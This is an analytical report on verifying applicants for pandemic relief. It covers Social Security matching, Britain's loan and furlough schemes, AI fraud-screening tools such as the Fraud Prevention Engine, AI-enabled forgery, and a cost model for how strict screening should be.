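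The committee expects that some of the 23,854 mismatches came from honest applicants. A nickname, a misspelling, swapped first and last names or a clerk's typing error can cause a mismatch. The committee can't estimate how many honest applicants were affected, partly because the Social Security Administration keeps its matching rules secret, including how it treats maiden names and hyphens. If one in 100 honest applicants had such an error, they would account for about a quarter of the mismatches. A Social Security number that was never issued is stronger evidence of a problem, but only 9 percent of the mismatches were of that kind, and one mistyped digit can produce such a number.

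A match doesn't prove that an applicant is honest, since a thief with a victim's full details will pass. The committee's estimate for unemployment insurance is $9.8 billion, at most a tenth of the $100 billion to $135 billion that GAO attributes to fraud. The share is small partly because many states had already compared claims with Social Security records before paying, which would have removed some of the mismatches. But much of the remaining fraud must have involved correct personal details, so this check could not have caught it.

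For the business loans, the text of the committee's alert attributes $55.8 billion to EIDL and $13.8 billion to PPP, but a chart reverses the two figures. The chart is more likely to be right, because applying the mismatch rates to the money each program paid out gives about $42 billion for PPP and $12 billion for EIDL.

The estimate also misses some suspect numbers, because PPP did not require a birth date and only 13 percent of its sampled records had one. About 95 percent of the records without a birth date matched, compared with 93 percent of those with one. Requiring a birth date would therefore have exposed more stolen numbers, along with more typing errors.

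The committee also left out 11,514 people whose details matched but who had died by the time of the test, because they may have been alive when they applied. The law does not let the Social Security Administration give the committee dates of death, so the committee has to get them from Do Not Pay. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's *Fraud Alert Follow-up* (2023) describes an earlier search that found $38 million in loans that used dead people's Social Security numbers, a tiny part of the total.

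### What a live check would need

Dieffenbach told Congress that checks like this could run before payment without "any undue delay". The test supports this only indirectly, because it used a single batch of old records and nobody was waiting for money. At the test's pace, the Social Security Administration would have checked about 1.3 million people in two weeks, while lenders approved nearly 1.7 million PPP loans in the first 14 days. But the agency says it carries out more than two billion verifications a year, or over five million a day, so it should have been able to handle the extra work.

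The main obstacle was getting permission to check applicants with the Social Security Administration. The committee could run its test because the CARES Act gave it special authority and it had a signed agreement with the agency. Other users need either the person's consent or a law that provides for the check, like the one that lets employers confirm that new hires may work. Social Security can also run checks for federal agencies whose health or income support programs are similar to its own. Unemployment insurance fits that description much better than a business loan does. By 2023, SBA had asked for access but had not received it, and officials thought they might need a new law. The committee warns that such agreements can take a long time to negotiate, so an agency that waits for an emergency to start will probably get its answers too late.

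The paying agency would also need a plan for applicants who fail the check. About 4 percent of the sampled records did not match, far fewer than the third of PPP loans that SBA's own rules flagged, but 4 percent of 67.5 million is still 2.7 million records. Staff would not need to read most of those files, because a website could ask applicants to check their spelling and try again, which would clear up many honest mistakes within minutes. Staff could then concentrate on applicants who failed twice.

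Comparing government records can also test eligibility. In May 2025 the committee compared PPP borrowers with people receiving federal housing aid for low incomes. In more than 40,000 cases the borrower had reported a much higher income to SBA than to the housing department. These loans totaled more than $860 million, or about $21,500 each, close to the $20,833 limit for a one-person business. One of the two incomes was probably false, but the comparison doesn't show which one, or whether a thief had used a tenant's name.

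### Bounce Back Loans: Britain's version of paying on trust

Britain used both approaches at once. Its Bounce Back Loan Scheme, launched in May 2020, resembled PPP. Banks lent small businesses up to £50,000, the government guaranteed every loan in full, and borrowers certified their own turnover, which determined how much they could borrow. Unlike PPP, the scheme did not offer loan forgiveness.

The best account of the scheme's weaknesses is HM Treasury's *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence* (2025), the final report of Tom Hayhoe, the government's Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner. The scheme opened within two weeks of the finance minister proposing it. The British Business Bank, the state-owned bank that ran it, formally warned on May 2 that the timetable would interfere with "robust controls and governance", and ministers ordered it to go ahead. In a later press release, the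 bank said it had put in place the key measures "consistent with the self-certification design" from the outset. This and the earlier warning can both be true, because the design ruled out most stronger checks.

Even so, the scheme at first lacked a check for duplicate loans, which would have taken seconds. Each business could have only one loan, but a bank could not see whether another bank had already made one. A shared database became available on June 2, and banks did not have to use it until June 25. Up to 2.3 percent of approved applications were for a second or further loan. In PPP, where SBA searched for duplicates in a single system from the first day, the figure was under 0.1 percent. Hayhoe thinks an earlier check alone could have prevented hundreds of millions of pounds in losses.

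By July 2020 banks had already paid out 69 percent of the money. The government's estimates of fraud have since fallen. The first, in the National Audit Office's *The Bounce Back Loan Scheme* (2021), was £4.9 billion out of £47 billion, or about 10 percent. The office, which audits public spending for Parliament, called that figure highly uncertain and noted that the government's advisers had lowered it to 7.5 percent of loans by October 2021. Hayhoe puts fraud and error at up to £2.8 billion, about 6 percent. Britain's public sector fraud agency believes the true total is higher, because the scheme's controls often miss borrowers who inflated their turnover.

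### Furlough: paying people the tax office already knew

The British government paid wage support through its tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC). The furlough scheme gave employers 80 percent of the wages of staff they had sent home, up to £2,500 a month per employee. A second scheme paid grants to the self-employed. Both were open only to people and firms with existing tax records, so a criminal could not set up a company in April and claim for it in May.

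| | Bounce Back Loans | Furlough | Self-employment grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Borrower's signed statement | Payroll tax records | Past tax returns |
| From announcement to opening | Within two weeks of the proposal | 31 days | 48 days |
| Speed once open | 69% of money paid by July 2020 | 99.5% of claims paid in six working days | 97.5% of claims paid in six working days |
| Total paid | £47 billion | £69 billion | £28 billion |
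| Estimated fraud and error | Up to 6% | About 5% for both HMRC schemes | About 5% for both HMRC schemes |

The British payment times come from the National Audit Office's *Implementing employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). Hardly anyone waited long once the schemes opened. But self-employed people got their first grant seven or eight weeks after the announcement, while the average American state took 38 days to make its first PUA payment. If British freelancers had behaved like JPMorgan Chase's customers, they would have cut their spending by about 16 percent by then.

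Most of that wait was spent building the system. HMRC built the furlough system in four weeks, although its major computer projects normally take about 18 months. The auditors asked their counterparts in 20 countries about their schemes. Most of those countries had started paying sooner, almost always by adapting an existing scheme. Germany and France, for example, already ran programs that paid part of workers' wages in a downturn.

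### What the tax records could not show

The British schemes had similar loss rates, about 5 percent for HMRC and 6 percent for the loans, but the rates don't measure the same thing. According to the National Audit Office's *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the Covid-19 pandemic* (2022), HMRC put fraud and error at £4.5 billion, of which £2.3 billion went to employers who claimed for furloughed staff who were in fact working. Tax records show that a worker exists and what she earned last month, but not whether she is working today. Without those claims, HMRC's rate would be about 2.3 percent.

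Even the £2.3 billion is a rough estimate, which HMRC made by projecting surveys from the scheme's first months over the next 15. In the auditors' own survey, 9 percent of furloughed workers said they had worked during furlough at their employer's request. In other surveys the share ranged from 7 to 34 percent.

Many workers had no way of knowing that their employer was claiming furlough money for them unless HMRC told them. Telling them would have provided a check without delaying any payment, but HMRC decided there were too many people to contact. It also rejected publishing the names of employers that claimed, for fear of deterring honest ones. By October 2020 it planned to do both in the scheme meant to replace furlough.

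The six-day target also limited how HMRC used the records it had. At first it did not ask employers how much they were claiming for each worker, and it had blocked only £10 million in furlough claims by October 2020. Over the life of its schemes, its screening stopped more than 65,000 claims worth £430 million, equal to less than half a percent of the money it paid out.

Tax returns also give little information about who needs help. About 18 percent of the money in the first three self-employment grants, or £3.5 billion, went to people whose turnover rose even excluding the grant. Most of this was legal, because the rules let people keep working while they claimed. For the last grant, from July 2021, HMRC asked claimants how far their turnover had fallen and paid less to those with smaller falls. The National Audit Office estimates that this saved up to £2.5 billion, although part of the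 drop in claims was due to the economy reopening. HMRC relied on claimants' word, but the question was specific and HMRC could later check the answers against tax returns.

### The people without records

HMRC kept its losses down partly by refusing whole groups. As many as 2.9 million people did not qualify for either scheme. Ministers excluded more than half of them on purpose, such as self-employed people with profits above £50,000. But about 1.3 million missed out because HMRC lacked the data to check them, roughly one for every nine people the schemes helped. They included:

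- about 700,000 company directors who paid themselves in dividends, which tax records do not separate from other investment income
- about 400,000 contractors who were between short jobs
- about 200,000 people who had become self-employed too recently to have filed a tax return

Some of these people didn't need help, and directors could still claim for any salary they drew. For those who did need it, the exclusion did more harm than a slow check would have, because a contractor who waits three weeks for a manual review is eventually paid.

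Later in the pandemic, the government admitted people who had become self-employed in 2019–20 but kept out most of the other excluded groups, on the grounds that nobody could verify their claims independently. Congress had chosen to cover the same kind of applicant through PUA, which led to more fraud.

Existing records also helped with recovery. HMRC has recovered £1.3 billion of an estimated £5.0 billion in fraud and error, about 26 percent. The rest of the British government has recovered about £0.5 billion of £5.9 billion, or 8 percent. Some of the difference is due to staffing, since HMRC had experienced investigators and planned to put about 1,000 people on the work. But it also knew who its claimants were and had their addresses.

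### Building the connection beforehand

The United States had comparable records in 2020. Employers report wages to the IRS, but SBA could not see those reports when PPP opened, and the CARES Act kept it from using tax records for EIDL. In 2023 SBA asked Congress for a direct electronic link to IRS data, like the one the Education Department has for student loans. It also suggested basing the size of emergency loans on payroll that businesses had already reported.

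Such a link would have kept owners from inflating their payrolls, because the size of the loan would have depended on wages they had already reported. The calculation would have taken less time than collecting payroll documents. The link would not have stopped a thief from applying in a real business's name, so SBA would still have had to confirm that the bank account belonged to the business.

SBA also wants to use the national directory of new hires, which could help show whether a business had real employees, but it needs a new law for that too. In its *Government Response to the Final Report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* (2026), the UK Government promises a review of data-sharing law so that agencies can exchange records faster in an emergency.

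Better connections won't help people who have no records yet. Their number depends partly on when the emergency comes. Britain locked down less than two months after its January deadline for tax returns, so HMRC had fairly fresh information on most self-employed people. The National Audit Office points out that a lockdown later in the year would have left out more of them. More frequent reporting would reduce the number of people without records, but a business that opened last week would still have to prove itself with documents that someone has to read.

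## How much would AI verification change, now that fraudsters have AI too?

AI can read application documents much faster than agency staff can, but it has also made those documents easier to forge. In the next emergency, an agency could use AI to score every application within minutes and shorten the queue for manual review. The agency would still need reliable records to check applicants against, and it could trust uploaded papers and selfies even less than in 2020. There is little evidence on how accurately AI separates fraudulent applications from honest ones, because agencies tend to report how much money their tools flag or save and seldom report how many honest applicants the tools stop.

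### How the Fraud Prevention Engine works

The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee has built a tool called the Fraud Prevention Engine, which Dieffenbach, the committee's director, describes as a proof of concept. The committee trained it on about 5 million EIDL applications. It combines three methods and can score about 20,000 applications a second.

Anomaly detection flags unusual applications without using past decisions about which ones were fraudulent. In the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's hearing record *Curbing Federal Fraud* (2026), Dieffenbach says such software can detect, for example, claims arriving at three times the rate expected on a Saturday night or in surprising numbers from one ZIP code.

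Supervised models learn from labeled examples, here the patterns and identifiers that the committee found in pandemic fraud cases. The committee has data on more than 127,000 known or suspected cases and a list of over 15 million potentially compromised details, such as bank accounts, email addresses and Social Security numbers, that fraudsters used or tried to use.

Fixed rules flag problems that need no statistics, such as an invalid Social Security number or employer tax number.

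The committee also looks for hidden links between applicants, using a database of 622 million items, such as phone numbers and addresses, and 1.65 billion connections between them. Software first has to work out whether "Robert J. Smith" on one form and "Bob Smith" on another are the same person, a step called entity resolution. One scheme that the committee investigated involved more than 100 applicants in 24 states, over 450 applications and $2.6 million in loans, and an official reading the files one at a time might have missed it.

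Each application gets a risk score, and the committee would then tell the paying agency and its inspector general whether it found no issues, irregularities such as an invalid identifier, or significant signs of a fraud scheme. The committee and the inspector general would look further into suspected schemes, while the agency would resolve the irregularities. During the pandemic, SBA staff and lenders dismissed many correct flags at that stage.

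At 20,000 a second, the engine could score all 36.7 million EIDL applicants in about half an hour, and the PPP loans that lenders approved in the first 14 days in less than a minute and a half. But even if it flagged only 1 percent of the EIDL applicants, SBA's 280 reviewers would need about 66 working days to read the files, so faster scoring would do little to shorten a flagged applicant's wait.

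### Why dollars flagged are a poor measure

In January 2026 Dieffenbach told the House hearing that the engine would have flagged at least tens of billions of dollars in "fraudulent claims" if it had been in use in March 2020. In February he told a Senate committee that the engine could have picked out payments worth tens of billions of dollars for a closer look. The February wording is more careful, because any screen also flags some payments to honest applicants.

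An agency could flag tens of billions of dollars by picking payments at random. EIDL paid out $405 billion, so flagging one dollar in 20 would yield about $20 billion, most of it paid to honest businesses. The table compares two hypothetical screens for EIDL, assuming that 10 percent of the money went to fraud.

| | Accurate screen | Inaccurate screen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud caught | 80% | 25% |
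| Share of honest money flagged | 2% | 8% |
| Fraud flagged | $32.4 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Honest money flagged | $7.3 billion | $29.2 billion |
| Total flagged | $39.7 billion | $39.3 billion |
| Precision, by dollars | 82% | 26% |

Both screens would have flagged "tens of billions", but the inaccurate one would have delayed four times as much money for honest applicants and missed $30 billion in fraud. An outsider would need the detection rate and the false positive rate to tell them apart. Neither Dieffenbach's testimony nor the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) gives these rates. The report covers the six months to March 2026 and describes the engine as a pilot. Dieffenbach has promised to track and share the engine's results.

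The 2020 estimate also depends on hindsight, because the engine learned from applications and fraud cases that did not exist until the pandemic programs had paid out money. On the day EIDL opened, the committee would have had the fixed rules and the anomaly detector, but no pandemic fraud cases to train the supervised models. It would also have had few links between applications. For example, the first of the 22 farm applications from one internet address had no earlier application to link to.

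The committee could run a fairer test with the data it already has by training the engine on the first few months of EIDL applications and scoring it on later ones, or on PPP loans. Investigators would then check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged applications, since only the unflagged ones can show how much fraud the engine missed. If 50 of 1,000 unflagged applications turned out to be fraudulent, the committee could estimate that roughly 4 to 6 percent of all unflagged applications were fraudulent.

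### What the models learn from

The quality of its labels limits how accurate a supervised model can be, and GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, has twice told Congress that this is the main obstacle. Thomas (2025), in *Fraud and Improper Payments*, suggested training on past payments sorted into accurate, improper without fraud, and fraudulent, but said it was unclear whether government data could reliably provide that. Thomas (2026), in *Fraud and Improper Payments*, added that if wrong labels produce too many errors, agencies could spend more time finding the AI's mistakes than they save by using it.

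Pandemic records are a poor source of labels for AI verification. About 2 million of SBA's EIDL fraud referrals were useless to investigators, California treated many people who never replied as fraudsters, and reviewers could not tell whether the recipients of 17.4 percent of PUA money were the right people.

Known cases are also a small and unrepresentative share of fraud. There were 119 million pandemic aid applications, about 940 for each of the committee's 127,000 cases, while GAO puts fraud in unemployment insurance at 11 to 15 percent of benefits. Some cases cover many applications, but most of the fraud is probably missing from the files. Investigators probably found the careless kind, such as a group of applicants who all used one bank account.

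Suppose 100 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and investigators found only the 20 that shared a bank account. The other 80 are labeled honest in the training data. A model that flags only the 20 looks perfect by those labels, while for a model that flags exactly the 100 fraudulent applications, 80 of the flags appear to be false alarms. Developers who trust the labels would choose the worse model. SBA's 2020 machine learning tool, which learned from earlier reviewers' decisions, had the same weakness.

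Thomas also warns of "data poisoning", in which someone alters the training data to change how a model behaves. Undetected fraud has a similar effect without anyone intending it.

Many of the Social Security numbers on the list of compromised details must belong to people whose identities thieves stole. Dieffenbach says the data could be used to flag future applications that share any of these details. A victim who applies honestly in the next emergency could then have to wait because a thief used their details in the last one. A flag justifies checking the applicant's identity, but not refusing the application.

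### Why the next program will look different

Some of the best clues to fraud in 2020 came from the payment formulas, such as EIDL applications that claimed exactly ten workers and PPP applications that listed salaries of exactly $100,000. A model trained on EIDL data could learn to treat ten workers as a warning sign, which would be useless or harmful in a program that bases payments on lost revenue or flood damage.

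Dieffenbach says the committee will adjust the engine for each program. That is harder for a new program with no known fraud to learn from. The committee will next oversee spending under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a 2025 law that provides hundreds of billions of dollars, mainly for defense, homeland security and agriculture. Most of the money will buy goods and services, where fraud can mean suppliers rigging bids or delivering inferior products. An engine trained on small-business loan applications will be of limited help there until it has new examples.

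Anomaly detection does not need examples of fraud, but it needs a baseline of normal applications, which is hard to establish in an emergency. By April 10, 2020, EIDL had received about 70 times as many applications as SBA usually received in a year. A detector trained on ordinary years would have flagged almost every application as unusual. If SBA had retrained it on the surge, it would have classified any sufficiently common type of fraud as normal.

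Adding more models may not help if they are all trained on the same data. Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026) give the example of the property company Zillow in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia paper about banking. Zillow used several models to value, bid for and resell homes, all trained on data from a period of rising prices. When the market slowed in 2021, the models were wrong in the same direction, and the company lost $881 million that year. Jagtiani and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between models as a sign of uncertainty and sending those cases to a person. That works only if the models are different enough to disagree. In the Fraud Prevention Engine, the fixed rules are the most independent part, because they do not depend on past fraud cases.

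Fraudsters also adapt once a check starts to work. If sharing a bank account gets applications flagged, organized groups will try to use more accounts. This helps by making fraud more expensive, but the engine will catch a smaller share of new fraud than its catch rate on old cases suggests.

Thomas told the House hearing that agencies should use the simplest method that gets the result. The example was SBA's retroactive screen of PPP loans, which used only fixed rules and still helped the agency find billions of dollars in improper loans.

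### Reading documents and drafting decisions

Unlike the 2020 screens, newer AI models can read a scanned tax form, pick out the payroll figure and compare it with the application, the bank statement and any record the government holds. The committee is already adding a feature to the Fraud Prevention Engine to look for anomalies in supporting documents. AI could read every page of every file, which few PPP reviewers had time to do.

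A reviewer who only reads the application catches applicants whose documents contradict each other, but not someone who invents a payroll and forges a matching tax form, as a typical PPP fraudster did. To catch that fraud, the reviewer, human or AI, needs a figure that the applicant did not supply.

GAO found that almost 772,500 PPP recipients had no quarterly wages on file in the national directory of new hires. That proves little by itself, because PPP also lent to self-employed people with no staff. But SBA fully forgave about $10 billion in loans to almost 15,000 of these recipients. Those loans averaged roughly $670,000 per recipient, while a person with no employees could borrow at most $20,833. Some of these firms may have reported wages through a payroll company under a different tax number, but a large loan to a business with no recorded wages is worth checking. A computer could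 find these loans with one simple rule, though SBA lacked legal access to the directory.

AI is more likely to help with the queue for manual review. Jagtiani and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank that gets 800 fraud alerts a day. About 90 percent are false alarms, and staff spend 15 minutes on each alert. In their example, an AI assistant groups related alerts, summarizes each case and recommends closing it, asking for more information or escalating it. Half as many alerts then need a person, and each takes 9 minutes, so the daily workload drops from 200 hours to 60.

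With the same savings, 280 reviewers could clear 125,000 flagged applications in about seven working days, compared with 22 without AI. For an unemployed worker, that difference could be worth several hundred dollars in spending. But the bank is hypothetical, and the 50 percent cut comes from a software vendor's account of trimming computer logs, which is a different task. The example also assumes that the bank still catches nearly all the fraud it caught before, and it doesn't account for the fraud the bank was already missing.

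Jagtiani and colleagues would also give the assistant a four-week trial. If it did no better than the old process, the bank would go back to manual review until someone had recalibrated the assistant. An emergency program would need a much shorter trial, because the first $349 billion of PPP money ran out in two weeks.

AI could also draft letters and decisions, including the notices that federal guidance requires when a state doubts a claimant's identity. If software had sorted California's unopened mail, matched each document to its claim and drafted a specific request for whatever was still missing, it might have saved many of the claims that the state disqualified over missing information. Processing claims this way might also have cost less than handling the appeals that followed.

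The committee already uses simpler software of this kind to read court judgments and indictments and draft letters proposing to bar the people named from federal business. Convictions are well suited to this because a court has already settled the facts. Drafting decisions on unemployment claims is riskier because a reviewer may accept a draft without looking closely. When Michigan reviewed fraud findings that staff had helped make, it overturned nearly half.

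Privacy rules may slow all of this down. Officials at five agencies told GAO that strict data security requirements might keep them from researching generative AI in some areas. Thomas warned the House hearing that once an agency combines everyone's records in one system to train an AI, their privacy depends partly on the AI's safeguards, which researchers have shown how to get around. An agency can avoid much of this risk by leaving records where they are and checking them with yes-or-no questions, as the committee did with Social Security numbers. GAO has also reported a severe shortage of federal staff with AI skills.

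### What agencies have measured so far

The Treasury has reported the largest potential gain from AI. In 2024 it set up a team to find better ways to stop improper payments, and Renata Miskell, a Treasury official, told the House hearing that new data and AI methods could have prevented about $28 billion of them in the previous year. For comparison, agencies reported $162 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2024. The $28 billion includes the effect of new data, so it does not show how much AI alone would add.

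Treasury's measured results come from plain data matching. Thomas reports that using Social Security's full death records for a year produced net benefits of $109 million. According to Miskell, a system that compares benefit rolls across states prevented $1.3 billion in duplicate payments in a year. Biometric Update's *New report warns federal fraud controls are falling behind* notes that Congress has since made Treasury's access to the death records permanent.

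Even a match against death records needs careful interpretation. GAO's preliminary review of health insurance tax credits found more than 58,000 recipients listed as dead, but apparently only 7,000 of them had died before enrolling.

Access to data has limited verification more than software has. In fiscal year 2024 only 4 percent of federal programs could use everything in Do Not Pay. Treasury expected all of them to have full access by the end of fiscal year 2026, and it screened about $3.7 trillion in payments that year, according to the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (2026). Its newer checks test whether a bank account is open and belongs to the payee, which might have stopped some of the EIDL loans that SBA sent to accounts other than those on the applications. As of January 2026, though, Treasury still could not check taxpayer numbers or incomes against the government's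 own records and was asking Congress for permission.

Other agencies also report success in dollars. *CMS, Education tout data-driven fraud prevention savings* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that in November 2026, Medicare's agency and the Education Department credited data-driven checks with savings. A savings total, like a total of dollars flagged, should be reported with the number of payments wrongly stopped.

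The committee's own models have done well at the narrower task of helping investigators decide where to look. SBA's inspector general received fewer than 1,000 hotline complaints a year before the pandemic and 6,000 a week early in it, and a committee model helped staff choose which to pursue. In the Blueacorn case, the committee's link analysis raised the number of potential subjects from 210 to 1,596 and the estimated loss from $13.6 million to $111.5 million. Good results in investigations do not show that a model is ready to hold up payments, because an error that wastes some of an investigator's time may cause a family to miss its rent if it delays a payment.

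### Togo measured who was left out

An emergency program in Togo went further in measuring its mistakes. Novissi, which began in April 2020, sent cash to people's mobile phones. Togo had no complete register of poor households, so for a later expansion the government used machine learning to choose recipients. Researchers surveyed a sample of people about their living standards and trained a model to predict poverty from patterns of phone use. The program then gave priority to the phone users the model ranked poorest.

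In a 2022 paper in *Nature*, Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues measured how often this machine-learning method wrongly left out poor people. It made 4 to 21 percent fewer of these errors than the location-based alternatives the government had considered, but 9 to 35 percent more than methods that would have needed a full register of households, which Togo didn't have.

The researchers could measure the errors because their survey was independent of the program's decisions. American agencies had no such independent measure of fraud, although the Labor Department's samples of ordinary unemployment claims come close. The comparison is limited because Novissi's model ranked people by need and did not look for lies. Poor people had no reason to hide their poverty from it, whereas a fraudster tries to look like an honest applicant.

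### Cheaper forgeries

An official in the Social Security Administration's inspector general's office said that the government is looking to AI to fight fraud while criminals are looking to it to commit fraud (Graham 2026, *AI ‘is changing the game’ in fraud threats and prevention efforts*).

Forged documents were a main method of PPP fraud before AI tools could easily produce them, and they cost money. Dieffenbach describes two people in Ohio who submitted applications with falsified tax documents for clients and took 15 to 20 percent of the proceeds, or about $3,100 to $4,200 on a $20,833 loan. Part of that fee paid for knowing how the programs worked, but AI can now do much of the remaining work for very little money, so more people can afford to attempt fraud.

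The best evidence of the scale of AI fraud comes from banking. Jagtiani and colleagues report that criminals no longer need technical skill to make convincing fake voices and videos, and can buy them as a service. In 2021 fraudsters in the United Arab Emirates used an imitation of an executive's voice to persuade a bank manager to transfer $35 million. Payment scams that once took two or three days of emails can now take less than 90 minutes.

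Banking surveys are less clear about how much of the damage AI has caused. In one, 79 percent of organizations faced attempted or actual payment fraud in 2024, but that figure isn't limited to fraud involving AI. The share that recovered at least three-quarters of the money they lost fell from 41 percent in 2023 to 22 percent in 2024, a drop that could have several causes. In Britain, cases in which criminals trick people into sending them money fell by 20 percent in 2024, and the losses fell by 2 percent. Jagtiani and colleagues credit banks' efforts to detect and interrupt suspicious payments. AI has therefore not made fraud unstoppable. But relief agencies have less experience than banks at interrupting payments, and nobody has published a count of AI-made forgeries in relief applications.

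Easier forgery can increase both the number of attempts and the share that get past reviewers, and the two effects multiply. Suppose 100,000 people submit forged papers and reviewers catch half, so 50,000 get through. If AI doubles the attempts and cuts the share caught to 20 percent, 160,000 get through, more than three times as many. A check that catches 80 percent of fraud, even when forgeries improve, would miss 20,000 attempts before AI and 40,000 after.

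AI can also look for forgeries, but this may work less well over time. Software can catch a tax form whose numbers do not add up, but forgers who use AI will make fewer such mistakes. An honest café owner's blurred photograph of a handwritten ledger could look more suspicious than a polished fake. Similar wording across applications will also be weaker evidence of fraud when honest applicants use the same AI tools to fill in their forms.

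### Which checks keep their value?

A check still works against fraudsters who use AI if passing it depends on something other than what the applicant submits. The table gives a judgment for each of the main checks.

| Check | Effect of AI forgery | What it misses in any case |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | None, since a liar never needed a forgery | Any false statement |
| Uploaded payroll or tax papers | Loses most of its value unless someone compares them with outside records | Well-made forgeries |
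| Selfie compared with an uploaded license | Loses value, by an amount that depends on how well the software spots fakes | Real people who do not qualify |
| Live video interview | Loses some value | Real people who do not qualify |
| Links between applications | Keeps much of its value, because fraudsters still need somewhere to receive the money | People acting alone |
| Social Security match | Little change | Thieves who have a victim's correct details |
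| Employers' wage reports and past tax returns | Keeps its value | New businesses, and people who have since gone back to work |
| Bank account in the payee's name | Keeps most of its value, if banks check their own customers well | People who lie under their own names |
| Identity check in person | Keeps most of its value | Real people who do not qualify |

Records that somebody else created before the emergency are the most reliable. An employer who reported a payroll of $30,000 to the IRS in January 2020 did not know that a larger figure would be worth money in April. A fraudster with time to prepare can still create a false record, for example by registering a company and leaving it idle. But that takes longer than forging a document, and a program can guard against it by accepting only records from before a fixed date.

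Checking these records would catch an owner who inflated a payroll, no matter how good the forged documents were, but not a thief who applied in the name of a real business. Programs usually guard against identity theft by asking for an identity document and an image of the applicant's face, and AI has made both easier to fake. AI therefore weakens identity verification the most, and that was already a weak point in the unemployment programs.

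An agency can make up some of the loss by checking that the bank account belongs to the person named on the application, since a thief then has to open an account in the victim's name or take over an existing one. It can also write to the address a government agency already has on file, or ask a few people to show their documents in person, as some states already allow. These checks take longer than a selfie, but an agency could reserve them for applicants whom the faster checks have not cleared.

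Those applicants will include many honest people. California's newer identity software still requires about one in five of the claimants it checks to upload a license and a selfie. People without good records therefore depend on the kind of evidence that AI has weakened most. If a million people claimed in the next emergency and the same share failed the quick check, 200,000 would need a slower one. An agency that no longer trusted selfies would have to find staff or post office counters to check them.

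## How strict should screening be in the next emergency?

An agency should flag only as many applications as its reviewers can check promptly. A screen that catches most fraud is worth having even if it wrongly flags one honest applicant in 20, provided reviewers clear the flagged files within a few weeks. If it wrongly flags much more than a quarter of honest applicants, delaying their aid can do more harm than the prevented fraud would have done.

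### A simple cost model

The losses under any screening policy are the fraudulent payments the agency never recovers, the harm to honest applicants it delays or wrongly refuses, and the expense of the reviews.

Suppose a program receives 1,000,000 applications for $10,000 each, and 10 percent are fraudulent. The agency later recovers 5 percent of the stolen money, close to the share of fraudulent unemployment payments that states recovered. Each day of waiting does $50 of harm to an honest applicant, slightly more than JPMorgan Chase's data suggest for an unemployed household after two months without benefits.

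The House Committee on Small Business (2023) calculated that SBA completed about 3,000 manual reviews a day, based on a total of 3.4 million. That average covers about three years, including weekends, and is the same pace as 280 people each reading 15 files every working day.

If the screen flags everyone at once and reviewers work through the files in random order, the average applicant waits half as long as it takes to clear the queue:

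cost of waiting = honest applicants flagged × (all flags ÷ reviews per day ÷ 2) × harm per day

The table compares paying everyone with two screens that each catch 80 percent of fraud.

| | No screen | Wrongly flags 5% | Wrongly flags 39% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud paid and not recovered | $950 million | $190 million | $190 million |
| Honest applicants flagged | 0 | 45,000 | 351,000 |
| Files to review | 0 | 125,000 | 431,000 |
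| Days to clear the queue | 0 | 42 | 144 |
| Cost of waiting | 0 | $47 million | $1.26 billion |
| Total | $950 million | $237 million | $1.45 billion |

Each screen prevents $760 million in fraud. The first adds only a small waiting cost, but the second costs more overall than having no screen. The second flags about eight times as many honest applicants, but their waiting costs 27 times as much, because each extra flag adds a person to the queue and lengthens the wait for everyone behind them.

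The 39 percent is the share of first-round PPP loans that SBA's screen flagged, so it includes some fraudulent loans. Across the whole program, SBA flagged about 31 percent of the borrowers it did not judge fraudulent. At that rate, waiting would cost $835 million, still more than the screen saves. The screen breaks even when it wrongly flags about 29 percent of honest applicants.

### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

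The $50 is the least certain number, because a day's wait might barely affect a household with savings but might cause a café with no cash left to lose its lease.

| Harm per day of waiting | Cost of waiting, 5% wrongly flagged | Cost of waiting, 39% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $9 million | $252 million |
| $30 | $28 million | $756 million |
| $50 | $47 million | $1.26 billion |
| $100 | $94 million | $2.52 billion |

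The less accurate screen is worth using only if a day's wait does less than about $30 of harm, while the more accurate one is worth using if the harm is anything up to about $810. An agency therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of the harm to justify the more accurate screen. Readers who think a dollar lost by a struggling household matters twice as much as one lost by the Treasury can use the row for double the harm.

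Longer waits also do more harm. If spending fell as JPMorgan Chase estimated, waiting would cost about $9 million with the accurate screen and $830 million with the other. The second figure assumes that spending keeps falling at the same rate for nearly five months, but the bank's data cover only two.

Flags rarely all arrive on one day. If applications came in evenly over 90 days, the accurate screen would produce about 1,400 flags a day, and 3,000 reviews a day would keep up with them. The other screen would produce about 4,800 a day, so its queue would still grow, but waiting would cost $471 million and the screen would be worth using. In 2020, applications came much closer to arriving all at once. The Congressional Research Service's *SBA as a Vehicle for Crisis Relief* reports that SBA received more than 4.5 million EIDL applications on April 10 alone, although SBA's inspector general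 gives that figure as the total through that date.

The fraud rate matters too. At 3 percent, a screen that catches 80 percent of fraud saves only $228 million, while the waiting caused by the 39 percent screen still costs about $1.27 billion. But the model holds fraud constant whatever the agency does. A program known to have no checks would attract more thieves, so the model understates the value of screening.

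It also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they cleared a quarter of the fraudulent files the screen flagged, the saving would fall from $760 million to $570 million. If they wrongly refused one in ten of the 45,000 flagged honest applicants, 4,500 people would lose $45 million in aid, about as much as the waiting costs. Reading all 431,000 files would cost less, about $14 million at an assumed $500 a day for each reviewer.

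### Reviewers set the limit

Screening should be less strict when the queue is longer, because each flag lengthens it further. With a 42-day queue, one more wrong flag costs about $1,420, of which roughly $1,040 is from the applicant's own wait and the rest from the delay to others. Catching one more fraud saves about $9,100 after subtracting the cost of delaying others, so it is worth about six wrong flags. With a 144-day queue, a wrong flag costs about $6,500 and catching a fraud saves about $6,600, so it is worth only one wrong flag.

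SBA expected its rule flagging mismatched business names to produce at least three wrong flags for each fraud. An agency should keep such a rule while its queue is short and suspend it if the wait reaches several months.

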